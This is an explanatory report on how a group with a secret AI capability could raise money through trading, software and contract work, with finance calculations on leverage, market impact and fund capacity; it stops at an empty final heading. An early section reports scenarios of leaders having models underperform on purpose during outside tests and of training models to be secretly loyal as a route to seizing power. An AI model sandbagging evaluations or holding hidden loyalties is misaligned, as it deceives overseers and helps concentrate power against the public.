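# Raising capital from a secret AI capability through trading, software and contract work

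## What a secret AI capability is and how it could be turned into money

A secret AI capability is something an AI system can do that only one organisation or group can use and that outsiders cannot confirm. The group might trade on it, sell its output, license inventions made with it or raise investment on its promise. To profit from being the only one with the capability, the group has to act before rivals build an equivalent. The lead window is the time between the group's first use of the capability and the day rivals catch up. How much money the group can raise in that time depends at least as much on markets, customers and brokers as on how good the AI is.

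A model can be restricted without being secret. Peers, in *Trump's Burdensome AI Regulation; Apple's Price Hike*, reported that OpenAI, at the Trump administration's request, was releasing its latest model only to a small group of companies, with the government approving each customer. Those customers can confirm what the model does. Internal deployment comes closer to secrecy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. AI companies already do this before a release (OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months), and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that a system could stay internal for its whole life. Six months of internal use does not necessarily mean a six-month lead window, because a rival may have had an equally good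 model in house all along, or may have needed another year after the release to build one.

### Three kinds of advantage

The simplest advantage is that the group has a better model, which can do something no available system can, such as forecast company earnings more accurately or finish a software project that public models botch.

A group can also have a faster or cheaper way of using an ability that everyone has. If a firm runs an ordinary coding model at a tenth of the usual cost, its code looks like everyone else's, so only its prices or its volume of work could reveal the advantage. A small company with no large model of its own could have such an advantage, but it could not train a better model, which takes a great deal of money and computing power.

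Advance knowledge of a release can also be turned into money. An employee who knows that a strong model will come out on Tuesday can bet on the release without having access to the model. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes bets of this sort by a handful of accounts on Polymarket, a site where people wager on future events, though the headline establishes only suspicion. Such knowledge loses its value once the release is announced, so it may be useful for only days, compared with months for a better model.

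### Who could hold one, and why it matters

Much of the thinking about who might end up with sole access to a powerful AI system comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They expect that fewer companies will be able to afford the most advanced systems, and that fewer people within those companies will get to use them. A chief executive can demand unrestricted and unmonitored access by arguing that it makes them more productive. Once AI systems do the research themselves, human researchers will no longer need the best models, and perhaps only senior leaders will keep access. Those leaders might also be able to hide how good the systems are, in the extreme case by having a model underperform on purpose when outsiders test it.

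Company leaders are therefore the most likely to hold a secret capability. In a later interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson pointed out that an AI company has exclusive access to its own systems by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in their development to get it. A few lower-level insiders are less likely holders. They see models early, but their employer owns the computers, and a business of any size needs a lot of computing. Their most usable advantage is probably what they know. A state project could have the longest lead (Forethought thinks government centralisation might give one of many years), but a state can tax and borrow, so it is mainly officials acting on their own account who would need to raise money in secret.

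The law still does little to stop a company from keeping an AI capability secret. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that no rule required a company to disclose publicly what its internal models could do. California and New York have since passed laws that cover internal use. Kwon and Casper found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that these laws call for confidential summaries of risk, do not define the trigger word "extensively" and provide no independent check. A regulator may now receive a summary, but investors, customers and rivals do not.

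Raising money from a secret AI capability matters because it could help someone gain power. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reported Amodei's dismay at how suddenly power had concentrated at the top of the AI industry. Forethought worries that a few people with sole access to AI that surpasses human experts in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking could seize control of a state, even an established democracy. Money is only one step towards that. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research, takes in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment, and builds factories and robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive has the robots build an army of drones. That much money is far outside experience (no company today earns even 1% of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme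 power concentration*), and it would have achieved nothing political without the drones. A fortune isn't strictly necessary either. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the executive takes power without fundraising, by training the company's models to be secretly loyal. A LessWrong essay, also called *Extreme power concentration*, borrows the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds, each convertible into the others, which implies that a fortune matters because its owner can exchange it for other kinds of power.

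### The routes, and three ways to measure them

Trading means buying and selling shares, currencies or other assets based on the model's forecasts. A group can instead sell software that the model wrote or that runs on the model. In contract work, the group completes separate jobs for clients, such as translation, data analysis or writing code. It can also raise money from investors in exchange for a share of future profits, though investors normally want some reason to expect those profits. If the AI makes inventions, the group can patent them or keep them as trade secrets, and license other firms to use them. A group that already has funds can buy companies, use its AI to run them better, and then take the profits or resell the companies.

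These routes can be compared on three measures. Speed to first cash is the time from starting a route to having money the group can spend. Capacity is the amount of money a strategy or market can take before further money earns nothing. Exposure is what the route reveals about the capability, and to whom.

In *The Last Invention of Man*, a piece of fiction by the physicist Max Tegmark published in Nautilus, a team inside an AI company secretly builds a self-improving system called Prometheus. The team uses it to do jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks such as transcribing audio. Customers pay after about eight hours, and each dollar spent on rented computing brings in more than two, so the team's money doubles three times a day. But tasks start to run short, and the team finds that it can earn no more than about $1 million a day without attracting unwanted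 attention.

The team next passes over the stock market, partly because new rules on derivatives have limited its options and partly because it expects to earn far more from its own products. It considers computer games, hoping to make $250 million in a week from a single title. But a game runs on the customer's machine, where the team could not contain code written by Prometheus and a skilled user might take it apart. So the team makes animated films instead. After three months, these bring in over $100 million a day, and by then outsiders are speculating that the company has strong AI.

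Tegmark made the numbers up, so they aren't evidence about real markets. But it is plausible that, as in his story, the quick way to make money would bring in little and the more lucrative one would be easy to notice. The story also shows that capacity can have two limits, one where there are no more customers and a lower one where people start asking questions.

### A small example, with the finance terms

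Suppose a group has $10 million and a model that is good at forecasting share prices and writing software. The group can trade, or it can sell a coding service. The figures below are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates.

In trading, the part of a return that comes from moving with the market is called beta, and it takes no skill to earn. If the market rises 10% and a fund that moves one for one with it rises 13%, beta accounts for 10 points. The other 3 are alpha, provided they do not come from a well-known style of investing, such as favouring small companies, that anyone could copy cheaply. A secret forecasting model is valuable for its alpha, since the group could get beta from an index fund.

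Suppose the model earns 20% a year above the interest on cash, all of it alpha, with a volatility of 10%. Volatility measures how widely returns swing around their average over a year. The Sharpe ratio is the return above cash divided by the volatility, which is 2 here. If returns follow a bell curve, a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 2 falls behind cash in about one year in 44. With a ratio of 0.5, this happens in nearly one year in three, and skill is hard to tell from luck.

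The group can enlarge its bets by trading with borrowed money (leverage). If it borrows another $10 million at the cash rate, its expected return on its own money doubles to 40% and its volatility doubles to 20%, so the Sharpe ratio stays at 2. After six months the group can expect a profit of about $2 million, give or take $1.4 million. It gets its cash quickly because American share sales settle one business day after the trade.

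The group would make that profit only if it could buy at the price it sees. Large orders push the price up while the buyer is still buying, and push it down again when the buyer sells, an effect called market impact. For $20 million spread over the shares of big companies, the effect would be very small. With a thousand times as much money, the same trades could cost more than the forecasts were worth, which limits the capacity of a trading strategy.

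In the coding service example, the group spends its $10 million on computing, staff and finding customers. It bills $200,000 in the third month and doubles its billing each month, reaching $1.6 million in the sixth. Its annualised revenue, the figure young software companies like to announce, scales a recent month up to a year and is then $19.2 million. Yet the group has billed only $3 million in total. If customers pay a month late, it has received $1.4 million, from which it still has to cover its costs. Comparing a company's annualised revenue with a trader's profit therefore means comparing projected sales with money already made.

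| | Trading | Coding service |
|---|---|---|
| First cash | Days | Three to four months |
| After six months | About $2 million expected profit, with wide swings | $1.4 million received, before costs |
| What sets capacity | Market impact | Demand, computing power and staff |
| Who sees what | The broker sees positions and profits | Customers see the work itself |

On these numbers, trading is ahead at six months, though selling work would overtake it within a few more months if billing kept doubling. Trading's lead depends on the starting stake, because trading multiplies money that a group already has, while selling work can start from very little. With $100,000 instead of $10 million, the same trading skill yields about $20,000 in half a year, but a service that can find a first customer and pay its computing bill may grow almost as before.

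Ways of making money from the capability differ in how they expose it, and how much. A broker can see that an account makes money but not why, and a good half-year has many ordinary explanations. Customers of the coding service receive the output itself. If it is clearly beyond what any public model can do, they will notice, and some may talk to rivals or work for them. A group whose only advantage is lower cost worries less about this, because its code contains nothing unusual for a customer to find.

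### The trouble with the evidence

Nearly everything known about these routes comes from public models or from firms that operate in the open. Kwon and Casper explain that this is because a system used only internally generates none of the user reports, research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that a released system does. Stix and colleagues looked for cases of long internal use and found only a handful, mostly from companies' voluntary disclosures.

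Each kind of evidence needs adjusting before it applies to a secret capability, and some adjustments raise the estimate of what a group could earn while others lower it. When researchers test a public model as a trader, other traders can run the same model, and their trading may already have removed any edge it had. A group with a better private model could do better than the test suggests. But simulated orders don't move market prices, which makes the test results look better than real trading would. AI software companies have real sales, but they advertise and name their customers, which a group guarding a secret could do much less. They also compete with firms that use similar models, which holds down their prices, and the sole holder of a capability would not face that pressure.

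Court cases and regulators' files are the most detailed records, but they cover only people who were noticed. A group that made a fortune from a secret capability and kept it secret would either be missing from this evidence or appear in it as an unusually good trading firm or software company.

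## The case for using an unreleased model instead of selling it

OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals make much of their money by selling access to their models. Customers subscribe to an app, or connect their own software to the model through an API and pay for the amount of text it processes. A company with a better model than anyone else's could instead keep it and do the profitable work itself. The argument for this is that some knowledge is worth most when only one party has it. That is largely true of trading, but much less true of most other uses of AI.

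### Altman's promise and Mollick's prediction

In 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the venture capital newsletter StrictlyVC that the company would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn investors a return. Video Highlight's *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part two (OpenAI)* summarises a second interview, from 2023, in which this "soft promise" to investors came up again.

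In a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interviewer reminded Altman that people had laughed at the original remark. Altman replied that perhaps people should take such remarks both seriously and literally. He said OpenAI had several times asked one of its current models what the company should do and received a good answer that its staff had missed.

Altman's remark contains the idea that a capable enough AI could find its own way to make money, so its owner would not have to choose a business beforehand. But he was talking about business advice, not a plan to trade in secret, and OpenAI went on to sell subscriptions and API access.

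Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in September 2024 that finance would be the first secret use of such a system, and he returned to the idea in March 2026. In a post quoted in gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), he wrote that the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI would "almost by definition" be in the financial markets, and that this "beats charging for API access". He therefore expected the first lab to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it is possible at all, to keep quiet for as long as it could.

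The phrase "almost by definition" makes sense for a system that is better than people at every kind of mental work. Anyone who can predict prices better than the market can profit by trading, without having to design a product or win over customers. Applying the phrase to a system that is superhuman only at some things requires a much bigger assumption. Such a system could prove theorems that no mathematician can and still be no better than a good analyst at predicting a retailer's next quarterly sales.

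### Why sharing an edge shrinks it

Mollick's post was a few sentences long and had no numbers in it. In 2026 a former quantitative trader, someone who had traded for a living using mathematical models and software, explained in more detail why an edge should be worth more in private. (An edge is any advantage that lets a trader expect a profit.)

Suppose bitcoin regularly costs 1% more on one exchange than on another, and that traders can exploit the gap on $100 million of bitcoin a year. A firm that buys on the cheaper exchange and sells on the other, which is called arbitrage, makes $1 million a year. If it tells a second firm about the gap, both accept slightly worse prices to win the same trades, and the gap narrows to perhaps 0.5%. On the same $100 million, the two firms together make $500,000, or $250,000 each if they split it equally. The first firm has lost three quarters of its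 profit, whereas it would have lost half if the gap had stayed at 1%.

The former trader's general rule is that the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. Each firm's share then falls with the square of that number:

| Firms with the edge | Gap left | Total yearly profit | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.5% | $500,000 | $250,000 |
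| 4 | 0.25% | $250,000 | $62,500 |
| 10 | 0.1% | $100,000 | $10,000 |

This is a rule of thumb, and the true loss could be smaller or larger. In the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot's standard model of competition, each firm decides how much to trade, knowing that everyone's orders move the price. If the price moves in proportion to the orders, two equal firms each earn four ninths, or about 44%, of what one would earn alone, so the first firm loses more than half its profit. If the two firms instead keep undercutting each other for the same trades, the profit falls to almost nothing.

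Selling the edge doesn't make up for this. If the second firm in the example handed over every dollar it made, the first would still have only $500,000, half of what it would have made by keeping the edge to itself. This is why people in finance joke about start-ups that plan to find alpha and sell it to hedge funds. An exclusive sale could work better in theory, because the finder would stop trading and could charge one buyer up to the full $1 million. But the buyer will want proof first, and proving that an arbitrage exists more or less means revealing it.

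The case for private use depends on buyers competing for the same gains. A hospital that uses a model to write up patients' notes benefits just as much when another hospital does the same, and the seller collects from both. A company that kept the model to itself would have to run hospitals to profit from it, adding them one at a time. The case is therefore strong for trading, and perhaps for races to patent a drug, but weak for most office work.

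### Could an AI company run a trading firm?

The former trader thinks a leading lab could start an internal trading firm and have it making $1 billion or more within a year, after paying for salaries and computing. This is one person's judgement, based on experience of the business rather than a worked plan. Making $1 billion would take a thousand arbitrages like the one above, but it is only about 0.5% of what the former trader estimates the whole trading industry takes in.

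The firm might start with strategies that mostly involve reading, such as trading on press releases and earnings reports. It could also make markets, which means offering to buy and sell at all times and earning the difference between the two prices, in places too small for anyone to bother with now. The former trader imagines 100 small markets in Chile, with $10,000 of trading a day and 1% to be made on it. A human trader's time costs more than that, but a model might do the job for $20. If each of the 100 markets trades that much, together they bring in $10,000 a day, or about $2.5 million over 250 trading days a year. The lab would need 400 such groups of markets to make its $1 billion, so most of the money would have to come from bigger markets, where it would compete with professionals.

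A well-known danger in market making is adverse selection, which means losing money by trading with someone who knows more. If a model offers to sell a share too cheaply, better-informed traders will buy it at once, while ignoring the model's sensible offers. The former trader concedes that, for this reason, the models of early 2026 were not good enough to trade unattended. Established firms also have years of records of their own orders and how the market reacted, which a newcomer lacks however clever its model is.

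A lab's advantage also depends on how much AI those firms already use. People who have worked in the industry disagree about this. Some think the big quantitative firms are slow to adopt the best models, while the former trader ranks them second only to the AI labs in their enthusiasm for AI. If the trader is right, a lab's advantage is only the difference between its private model and the public ones its competitors already use.

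A broader objection is that companies do better when they specialise. The owner of a shopping centre lets its units to shops and doesn't try to sell shoes. Why should an AI lab be different? The former trader's answer is that coffee shops and shoe shops make thin margins from skills that are easy to find, so the landlord gives up little by collecting rent. Trading can have enormous margins, and they shrink when others get the same tools. The missing skills are for hire, and many people at the labs used to be traders. (The former trader suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic have more of them than any trading firm now does, which seems high.)

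That answer is less convincing for drug development, where a lab would need people who can run clinical trials and its managers would have trouble judging their work. Lab executives understand software and can easily hire for it, so labs may well start internal software companies before internal drug companies. Investors seem to take the threat of competition from labs seriously. IBM's shares fell sharply in February 2026 after Anthropic showed an interest in converting old programs written in COBOL, a language many of IBM's customers still depend on.

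Altman told a16z that he used to oppose vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, and that he had been wrong. By August 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI不会做所有生意，更不会“吞掉整个经济*, he was saying that OpenAI should not take over every product and should concentrate on general intelligence, models, chips and data centres. The two positions are compatible if he wants to own the infrastructure beneath the model and leave most uses of the model to others. He also said that Sora, OpenAI's video app, was a good project but worth dropping to free computing power and staff for more important work. A trading desk would have to compete for the same staff, though it would probably need far less computing power than a video service.

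### What a lab gives up by not selling

The biggest labs could easily lose more revenue by not selling their best model than they would make by trading with it. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $44 billion in the spring of 2026. The former trader doubts that a lab can charge ten times as much for a slightly better model, because most customers don't need the extra intelligence, and guesses that 20% more is realistic. A 20% premium on $44 billion would bring in $8.8 billion a year, or $4.4 billion over a six-month lead. The real figure is probably lower, because not every customer would pay the premium, but even half of it, $2.2 billion, is more than a $1 billion trading firm would earn in a year.

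Labs could reduce this loss by continuing to sell their second-best models, or versions without the abilities that matter for trading on earnings reports, as the former trader expects them to. That would preserve most of the revenue unless customers left for a rival that was selling its best model, which they could easily do.

A small group with no customers has no sales revenue to lose by keeping a model private. A lab executive who uses the model for private gain doesn't bear the loss either, because the company loses that revenue. The argument for private use is therefore stronger for the group and the executive than for the labs it was written about, although they would also have less money to trade with.

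The former trader also expects labs to keep models back because they will run out of investors willing to fund their losses, perhaps after one more round. This reason seems weaker, because labs can list on the stock market, where AI shares are in high demand. Their losses also come largely from buying computing power for research and future growth. A lab could switch some of those machines to serving customers, keep perhaps 50 to 70% of the price after running costs, and be in profit within weeks or months if demand held up, which is much quicker than starting a trading firm.

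### How the length of the lead changes the choice

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in July 2026, argues that whether a lab should sell access to its best model depends on the size of its lead. If one or two labs are far ahead, they should sell access at a high markup. If several labs have equally good models, none can charge much for access, and the profit comes from products built on the models. If a lab has only a narrow lead, as OpenAI and Anthropic did according to the newsletter, its best move may be to withhold its newest model and use it to build products that competitors cannot match with older models.

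Mollick predicts nearly the opposite. He expects a lab to keep its model secret when it is far ahead of everyone, which is when Big Technology would have it sell. They differ because they have different businesses in mind. A lab with a long lead can charge its customers a great deal, but it could also trade for a long time without rivals competing away its edge. Which earns more depends on how much money the markets can absorb. Big Technology's scenario also involves much less secrecy than Mollick's, because the lab would advertise its products and hide only the model that made them.

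A short lead is a problem for the trading plan. Some rivals catch up by distillation, or training a model on a better one's answers. The former trader first estimated that makers of open models, which anyone can download, needed 6 to 12 months to catch up this way, and later said it was closer to six. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, so keeping it private should lengthen the lead somewhat, but they would still catch up through their own research. If the trading firm takes most of a year to build, rivals may have an equivalent model before the firm earns its first billion.

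The plan can still work if the lab always has a newer model in reserve. Each model gives an edge for only about six months, but the trading firm can stay ahead by switching to the next one. A large lab might manage this. Altman told a16z that OpenAI gets to see a year or two in advance, and in October 2026 he said that its best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026). A small group with a single breakthrough has nothing in reserve, so each month it spends hiring traders and opening accounts uses up part of its only lead.

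### Altman's rejection of hoarding

Altman has repeatedly said in public that OpenAI will not keep a model for its own use instead of selling it. At BlackRock's infrastructure summit in March 2026, he described a future in which people buy intelligence "on a meter", as they buy electricity or water. He also said he expected AI systems to someday spend billions of dollars on a single valuable problem (transcribed in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). If customers will pay that much, a lab can take a large share of the value of its best model without entering their business.

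In July, when an interviewer asked Sam Altman about hoarding the technology, he said he wanted to put it "in everyone's hands" and called the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing", Big Technology reported. In August he repeated his worry about control by a few companies or people, in an interview covered by SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He went further in October. According to Huxiu, he attributed to Anthropic the position that one San Francisco lab should control the technology and hand out the gains, and he called that unacceptable.

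These statements are consistent with each other and with what OpenAI has done so far. They are also what one would expect from the head of a company that makes its money by selling access, and they do not bind OpenAI if its finances change. Big Technology thought hoarding unlikely but did not rule it out. A lab can also end up with a better model than it sells for reasons unrelated to profit. In the October interview, Altman said that OpenAI had paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed an internal test of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

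## How fast trading profits can compound and how much markets can absorb

A group that trades with a private model is limited at first by how fast it can safely reinvest its profits. As its capital grows, its orders become large enough to move prices against it. Simple algebra gives a rough estimate of both limits, which can be checked against the results of the most successful trading firms.

### The best amount to borrow

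Even a trader with a real edge can borrow too much. Borrowing multiplies the expected return, but it also widens the swings in the account's value, and gains and losses compound. An account that rises 50% and then falls 50% has an average return of zero but has lost 25% of its value. Wider swings make this loss bigger.

Logarithms help here because they turn multiplication into addition. For a small return r, the logarithm of 1 + r is roughly r − r²/2. Suppose a strategy earns m a year above the interest on cash and has a variance of v, which is its yearly volatility squared. Leverage, L, is the size of the trader's positions divided by the trader's own money. It multiplies the average return by L and the average squared return by L², so the account's yearly growth above cash, measured in logarithms, is:

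g(L) = L·m − L²·v/2

The benefit of leverage rises in proportion to L, while the damage from swings rises with the square of L. Growth peaks where the slope, m − L·v, is zero, which gives L = m/v. This is called the Kelly leverage, after John Kelly, the Bell Labs scientist who derived it in 1956. At this leverage, the growth rate is m²/(2v). Since the Sharpe ratio is m divided by the square root of v, the fastest possible growth rate is half the square of the Sharpe ratio. At twice the Kelly leverage, the benefit and the damage cancel, and the account typically grows no faster than cash.

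Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, applied Kelly's result to a concentrated portfolio of AI shares with a very generous edge of 40% a year and a volatility of 50%. The variance is 0.25, so the best leverage is 0.40/0.25, or 1.6, and the growth rate is 0.32 a year. Over half a year, growth is 0.16, a typical gain of 17%. At a leverage of 4, the growth rate is 1.6 − 2, or −0.4 a year, so the typical account loses a third of its value relative to cash in a year. The expected return is still very high because a few very lucky accounts pull up the average.

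A lucky trader can also earn far more than the 17%. At the best leverage, Brown's portfolio doubles in six months about once every three years. A six-month gain of 439%, which the AI-focused fund Situational Awareness had just reported, would occur less than once a century. So a very high return over a short period suggests that the trader borrowed too much and got lucky.

The formula assumes that the trader knows the true edge, which a group with a new model won't. If the real edge is half what the group believes, it will use twice the optimal leverage and its growth will fall to zero. Many traders therefore bet less than the formula recommends. Half the Kelly leverage gives three quarters of the maximum growth with half the volatility.

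### What a hundredfold gain would take

Turning $10 million into $1 billion in six months means multiplying it by 100, and the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. An account's logarithmic growth over half a year is typically at most a quarter of its squared Sharpe ratio. Growth of 4.6 therefore requires a squared ratio of about 18.4, or a Sharpe ratio of about 4.3.

| Sharpe ratio | Typical multiple after six months, Kelly leverage | Same, half the Kelly leverage | Yearly volatility at Kelly leverage |
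|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (Brown's case) | 1.17 | 1.13 | 80% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 200% |
| 3 | 9.5 | 5.4 | 300% |
| 4.3 | 100 | 32 | 430% |

A yearly volatility of 430% is about 27% a day, so the group would lose about a quarter of its money on an ordinary bad day. If the unlevered strategy had a volatility of 10%, the group would need positions worth 43 times its own funds, and a broker would be very unlikely to lend a newcomer that much. The formula also assumes that the trader can adjust positions continuously and that prices never jump. With 43 times leverage, a single 2.4% jump against the group would wipe out its account.

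The more realistic way to achieve a high Sharpe ratio is to make many unrelated bets, since their errors partly cancel. The ratio rises with the square root of the number of independent bets, so raising it from 2 to 4.3 takes more than four times as many bets of the same quality. An AI that can study thousands of companies at once might manage this better than a team of analysts. However, its forecasts could easily share a hidden assumption, such as one about interest rates, which would make thousands of positions behave like a few independent bets.

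### How large orders move the price

Traders split a large order into many small ones and send them to the market over minutes or days. As Tóth, Lempérière and colleagues (2011), in *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets*, describe it, the average price move between the first and last of these trades follows a square-root law:

impact = Y·s·√(Q/V)

Here s is the asset's daily volatility, Q is the total amount traded, V is the market's daily volume, and Y is a constant close to 1. An order for 1% of a day's volume moves the price by about a tenth of a normal day's movement. An order four times as large moves it only twice as far. Small orders therefore cost more than their size would suggest, though large ones still cost more per dollar traded.

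The square-root law has strong support. Tóth and colleagues at the hedge fund Capital Fund Management fitted it to nearly 500,000 of the firm's own futures trades. They found an exponent of 0.5, which is a square root, for some contracts and 0.6 for others. That study covered only one firm's trades, but *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) used eight years of records covering every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Across 2,299 datasets on heavily traded shares, the average exponent was 0.489, or 0.500 after correcting for a small statistical bias. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) tested Apple's shares and found that a square root fits much better than a straight line.

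Staying anonymous, so that nobody knows a group's orders are well informed, probably wouldn't reduce their impact much. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports an experiment on Tokyo data that scrambled traders' identities and assembled artificial large orders from unrelated small ones. The artificial orders had the same impact as the real ones, which suggests that impact comes mostly from the mechanics of buying and selling, and much less from other traders guessing what a buyer knows.

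### The most profitable size

Suppose each dollar the group trades would earn a if its orders left the price alone. If the group pays the full impact on every dollar, its profit is a·Q − Q·Y·s·√(Q/V). Setting the slope to zero gives a = (3/2)·Y·s·√(Q/V), and the most profitable amount is then:

Q = V·(2a/(3Y·s))²

At this size, impact takes two thirds of the edge, and the group keeps a·Q/3.

The American stock market is the obvious place to apply the formula. Bloomberg's *US Stock Turnover Tops $1 Trillion a Day Amid Trading Surge* (2026) put average turnover in January at $1.03 trillion a day. Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026) put it at a record $1.29 trillion in June. SIFMA's *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2026) shows that the number of shares traded fell by a quarter in July. If the dollar value fell by the same proportion, July turnover was a little under $1 trillion a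 day, so $1 trillion is a sensible round figure for V.

With an edge of 0.2% per dollar, a daily volatility of 2% and Y = 1, profit is highest when trading about $4.4 billion a day. That earns about $3 million a day, or $740 million over 250 trading days. Trading more reduces the profit, which falls to zero at $10 billion a day.

Profit rises with the cube of the edge, because a better forecast earns more on each dollar and also makes it worth trading more dollars. Doubling the edge from 0.2% to 0.4% multiplies the profit by eight, to $24 million a day, while halving it from 0.2% to 0.1% leaves less than $400,000. To make the $1 billion a year that the former quantitative trader thought possible, an AI lab would need an edge of about 0.22% on nearly $5.4 billion of shares every day.

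A small group would take years to reach the limit of what the market can absorb. A group with $10 million, and a broker that lets it hold positions worth four times that, would make $80,000 a day at a 0.2% daily return on $40 million. After six months of reinvesting, with no losing streaks, it would have about $27 million. At that pace, it would need more than two years to build up the $1.1 billion of its own money required to fill the $4.4 billion capacity. A company that started with $1.1 billion would reach the limit on the first day, and its profits would stay at about $3 million a day however much it reinvested.

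### How far to trust the $3 million

Profit is inversely proportional to the square of the constant Y. Sato and Kanazawa found an average Y of 0.84 when they measured it stock by stock and 1.5 when they measured it trader by trader. Vasaikar's estimate for Apple is 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for the likelihood that some orders attributed to one trader came from several. Across these estimates, daily profit ranges from $1.3 million at Y = 1.5 to $26 million at Y = 0.34.

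The formula also overstates the cost of buying and omits the cost of selling. The price climbs as the group buys, so its early purchases are cheaper than its last. If the climb follows the square-root law, the average cost is two thirds of the final impact, and the maximum daily profit rises to about $6.7 million. But if selling the shares later costs as much as buying them, the maximum falls to about $1.7 million. Commissions, interest on borrowed money and the gap between buying and selling prices reduce it further.

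*Co-impact* (2018) finds that the square-root law works reasonably well for orders between 0.1% and 10% of the volume. For very small orders, *Order flow and price formation* (2021) finds that impact is closer to proportional to order size. The example, at 0.44% of the volume, is well inside the 0.1% to 10% range. An edge of 1% would call for trading 11% of the market, where the formula is little more than a guess. According to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), the law also describes orders that traders carry out neither very quickly nor very slowly. If a forecast were useful for less than a minute, the group would have to trade faster and pay more.

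*Co-impact* also describes how, when several investors buy the same share on the same day, the price responds to their combined order, so each pays more because of the others' trading. A group that keeps its forecasts secret avoids much of this cost, unless rivals' models produce the same forecasts.

However, the calculation covers only one edge in one country's shares. The group could also trade bonds, currencies, commodities and foreign shares, and each edge has its own capacity. Eight unrelated edges of 0.2% would earn as much as a single edge of 0.4%.

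### Medallion's size cap

Research on well-known strategies finds that those that trade less often can absorb much more money. Robert Korajczyk and Ronnie Sadka estimated in 2004 that a single fund could put $5 billion or more, at 1999 market values, into buying recent winners and selling recent losers before the apparent profit vanished. Andrea Frazzini, Ronen Israel and Tobias Moskowitz later studied about $1 trillion of real trades by a large money manager. Its trading costs were so much lower than academics had assumed that the capacity of slow strategies was more than ten times the earlier estimates. But strategies that bet on short-term reversals trade constantly, and at scale their costs exceeded their profits. A group with a lead of a few months needs quick results, which pushes it towards fast strategies, where capacity is smallest.

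The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, is the most successful fund on record and the best evidence of what a secret and superior forecasting method can earn. It averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* gives a compound return of 63.3% over the same period, after trading costs, from thousands of short-term positions. The gap between the two averages implies a yearly volatility of roughly 30%, and so a Sharpe ratio of about 2. For that ratio, the Kelly formula gives a volatility of 200%, so the fund took a small fraction of the risk that the formula allows.

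At 63.3% a year, $10 million would grow to about $40 trillion in 31 years. The fund never came close to that size because its managers kept it small. According to Fortune (2024), Jim Simons, the firm's founder, believed that the fund's algorithms would stop working if it grew too large. He stopped taking new money from clients in 1993, removed all outside investors in 2005 and paid out the profits every year. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, puts the fund at around $10 billion in its later years. At its average return, the fund would have earned $6.6 billion a year, or about $26 million per trading day, nine times the figure in the example above.

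Renaissance managed more money than that, but it had to use other methods. Bloomberg reported that its assets had reached $35.4 billion by September 2007, as Simons added funds for outsiders. Those bigger funds have generally done less well. In 2016, a slow year for Medallion, it returned 25% after its very high fees, while two of the larger funds returned 21.5% and 10.7%, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). When Simons died in 2024, his fortune was about $31.8 billion, which had taken him more than three decades to build.

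### Why there is anything left to earn

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why professional traders can't remove every profitable opportunity. If prices reflected everything that research could discover, nobody would pay for research, since anyone could get its benefits free by looking at the price. But without research, prices couldn't reflect its findings.

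In this model, each trader decides whether to pay a fixed cost to learn about a share's future value. As more traders pay, the price reflects more of what they know, and the advantage of paying shrinks. Traders stop paying when the advantage only just covers the cost. Random buying and selling keeps the price from reflecting everything they know, so research always earns some reward.

That reward depends on what research costs the existing firms. A group whose AI does the same work for a tenth of the cost keeps the difference as long as its rivals still pay the old price. Once the rivals have the same AI, more traders become informed and the reward shrinks to match the new cost. But cheaper research alone saves the group only the wages of some analysts. To make billions, it would need to learn things that other traders could not find out however much they spent.

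Accurately predicting companies' results may not be enough to profit from trading their shares. SIFMA, a trade association for American securities firms, looked at large companies that beat forecasts of both sales and earnings for the second quarter of 2026. The next day, 104 of their share prices rose and 106 fell. A model that had predicted only that these 210 companies would beat forecasts would have done no better than chance at predicting whether their shares would rise or fall. It would also have needed to predict what the companies would say about the future and how investors would react.

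### What trading firms take in

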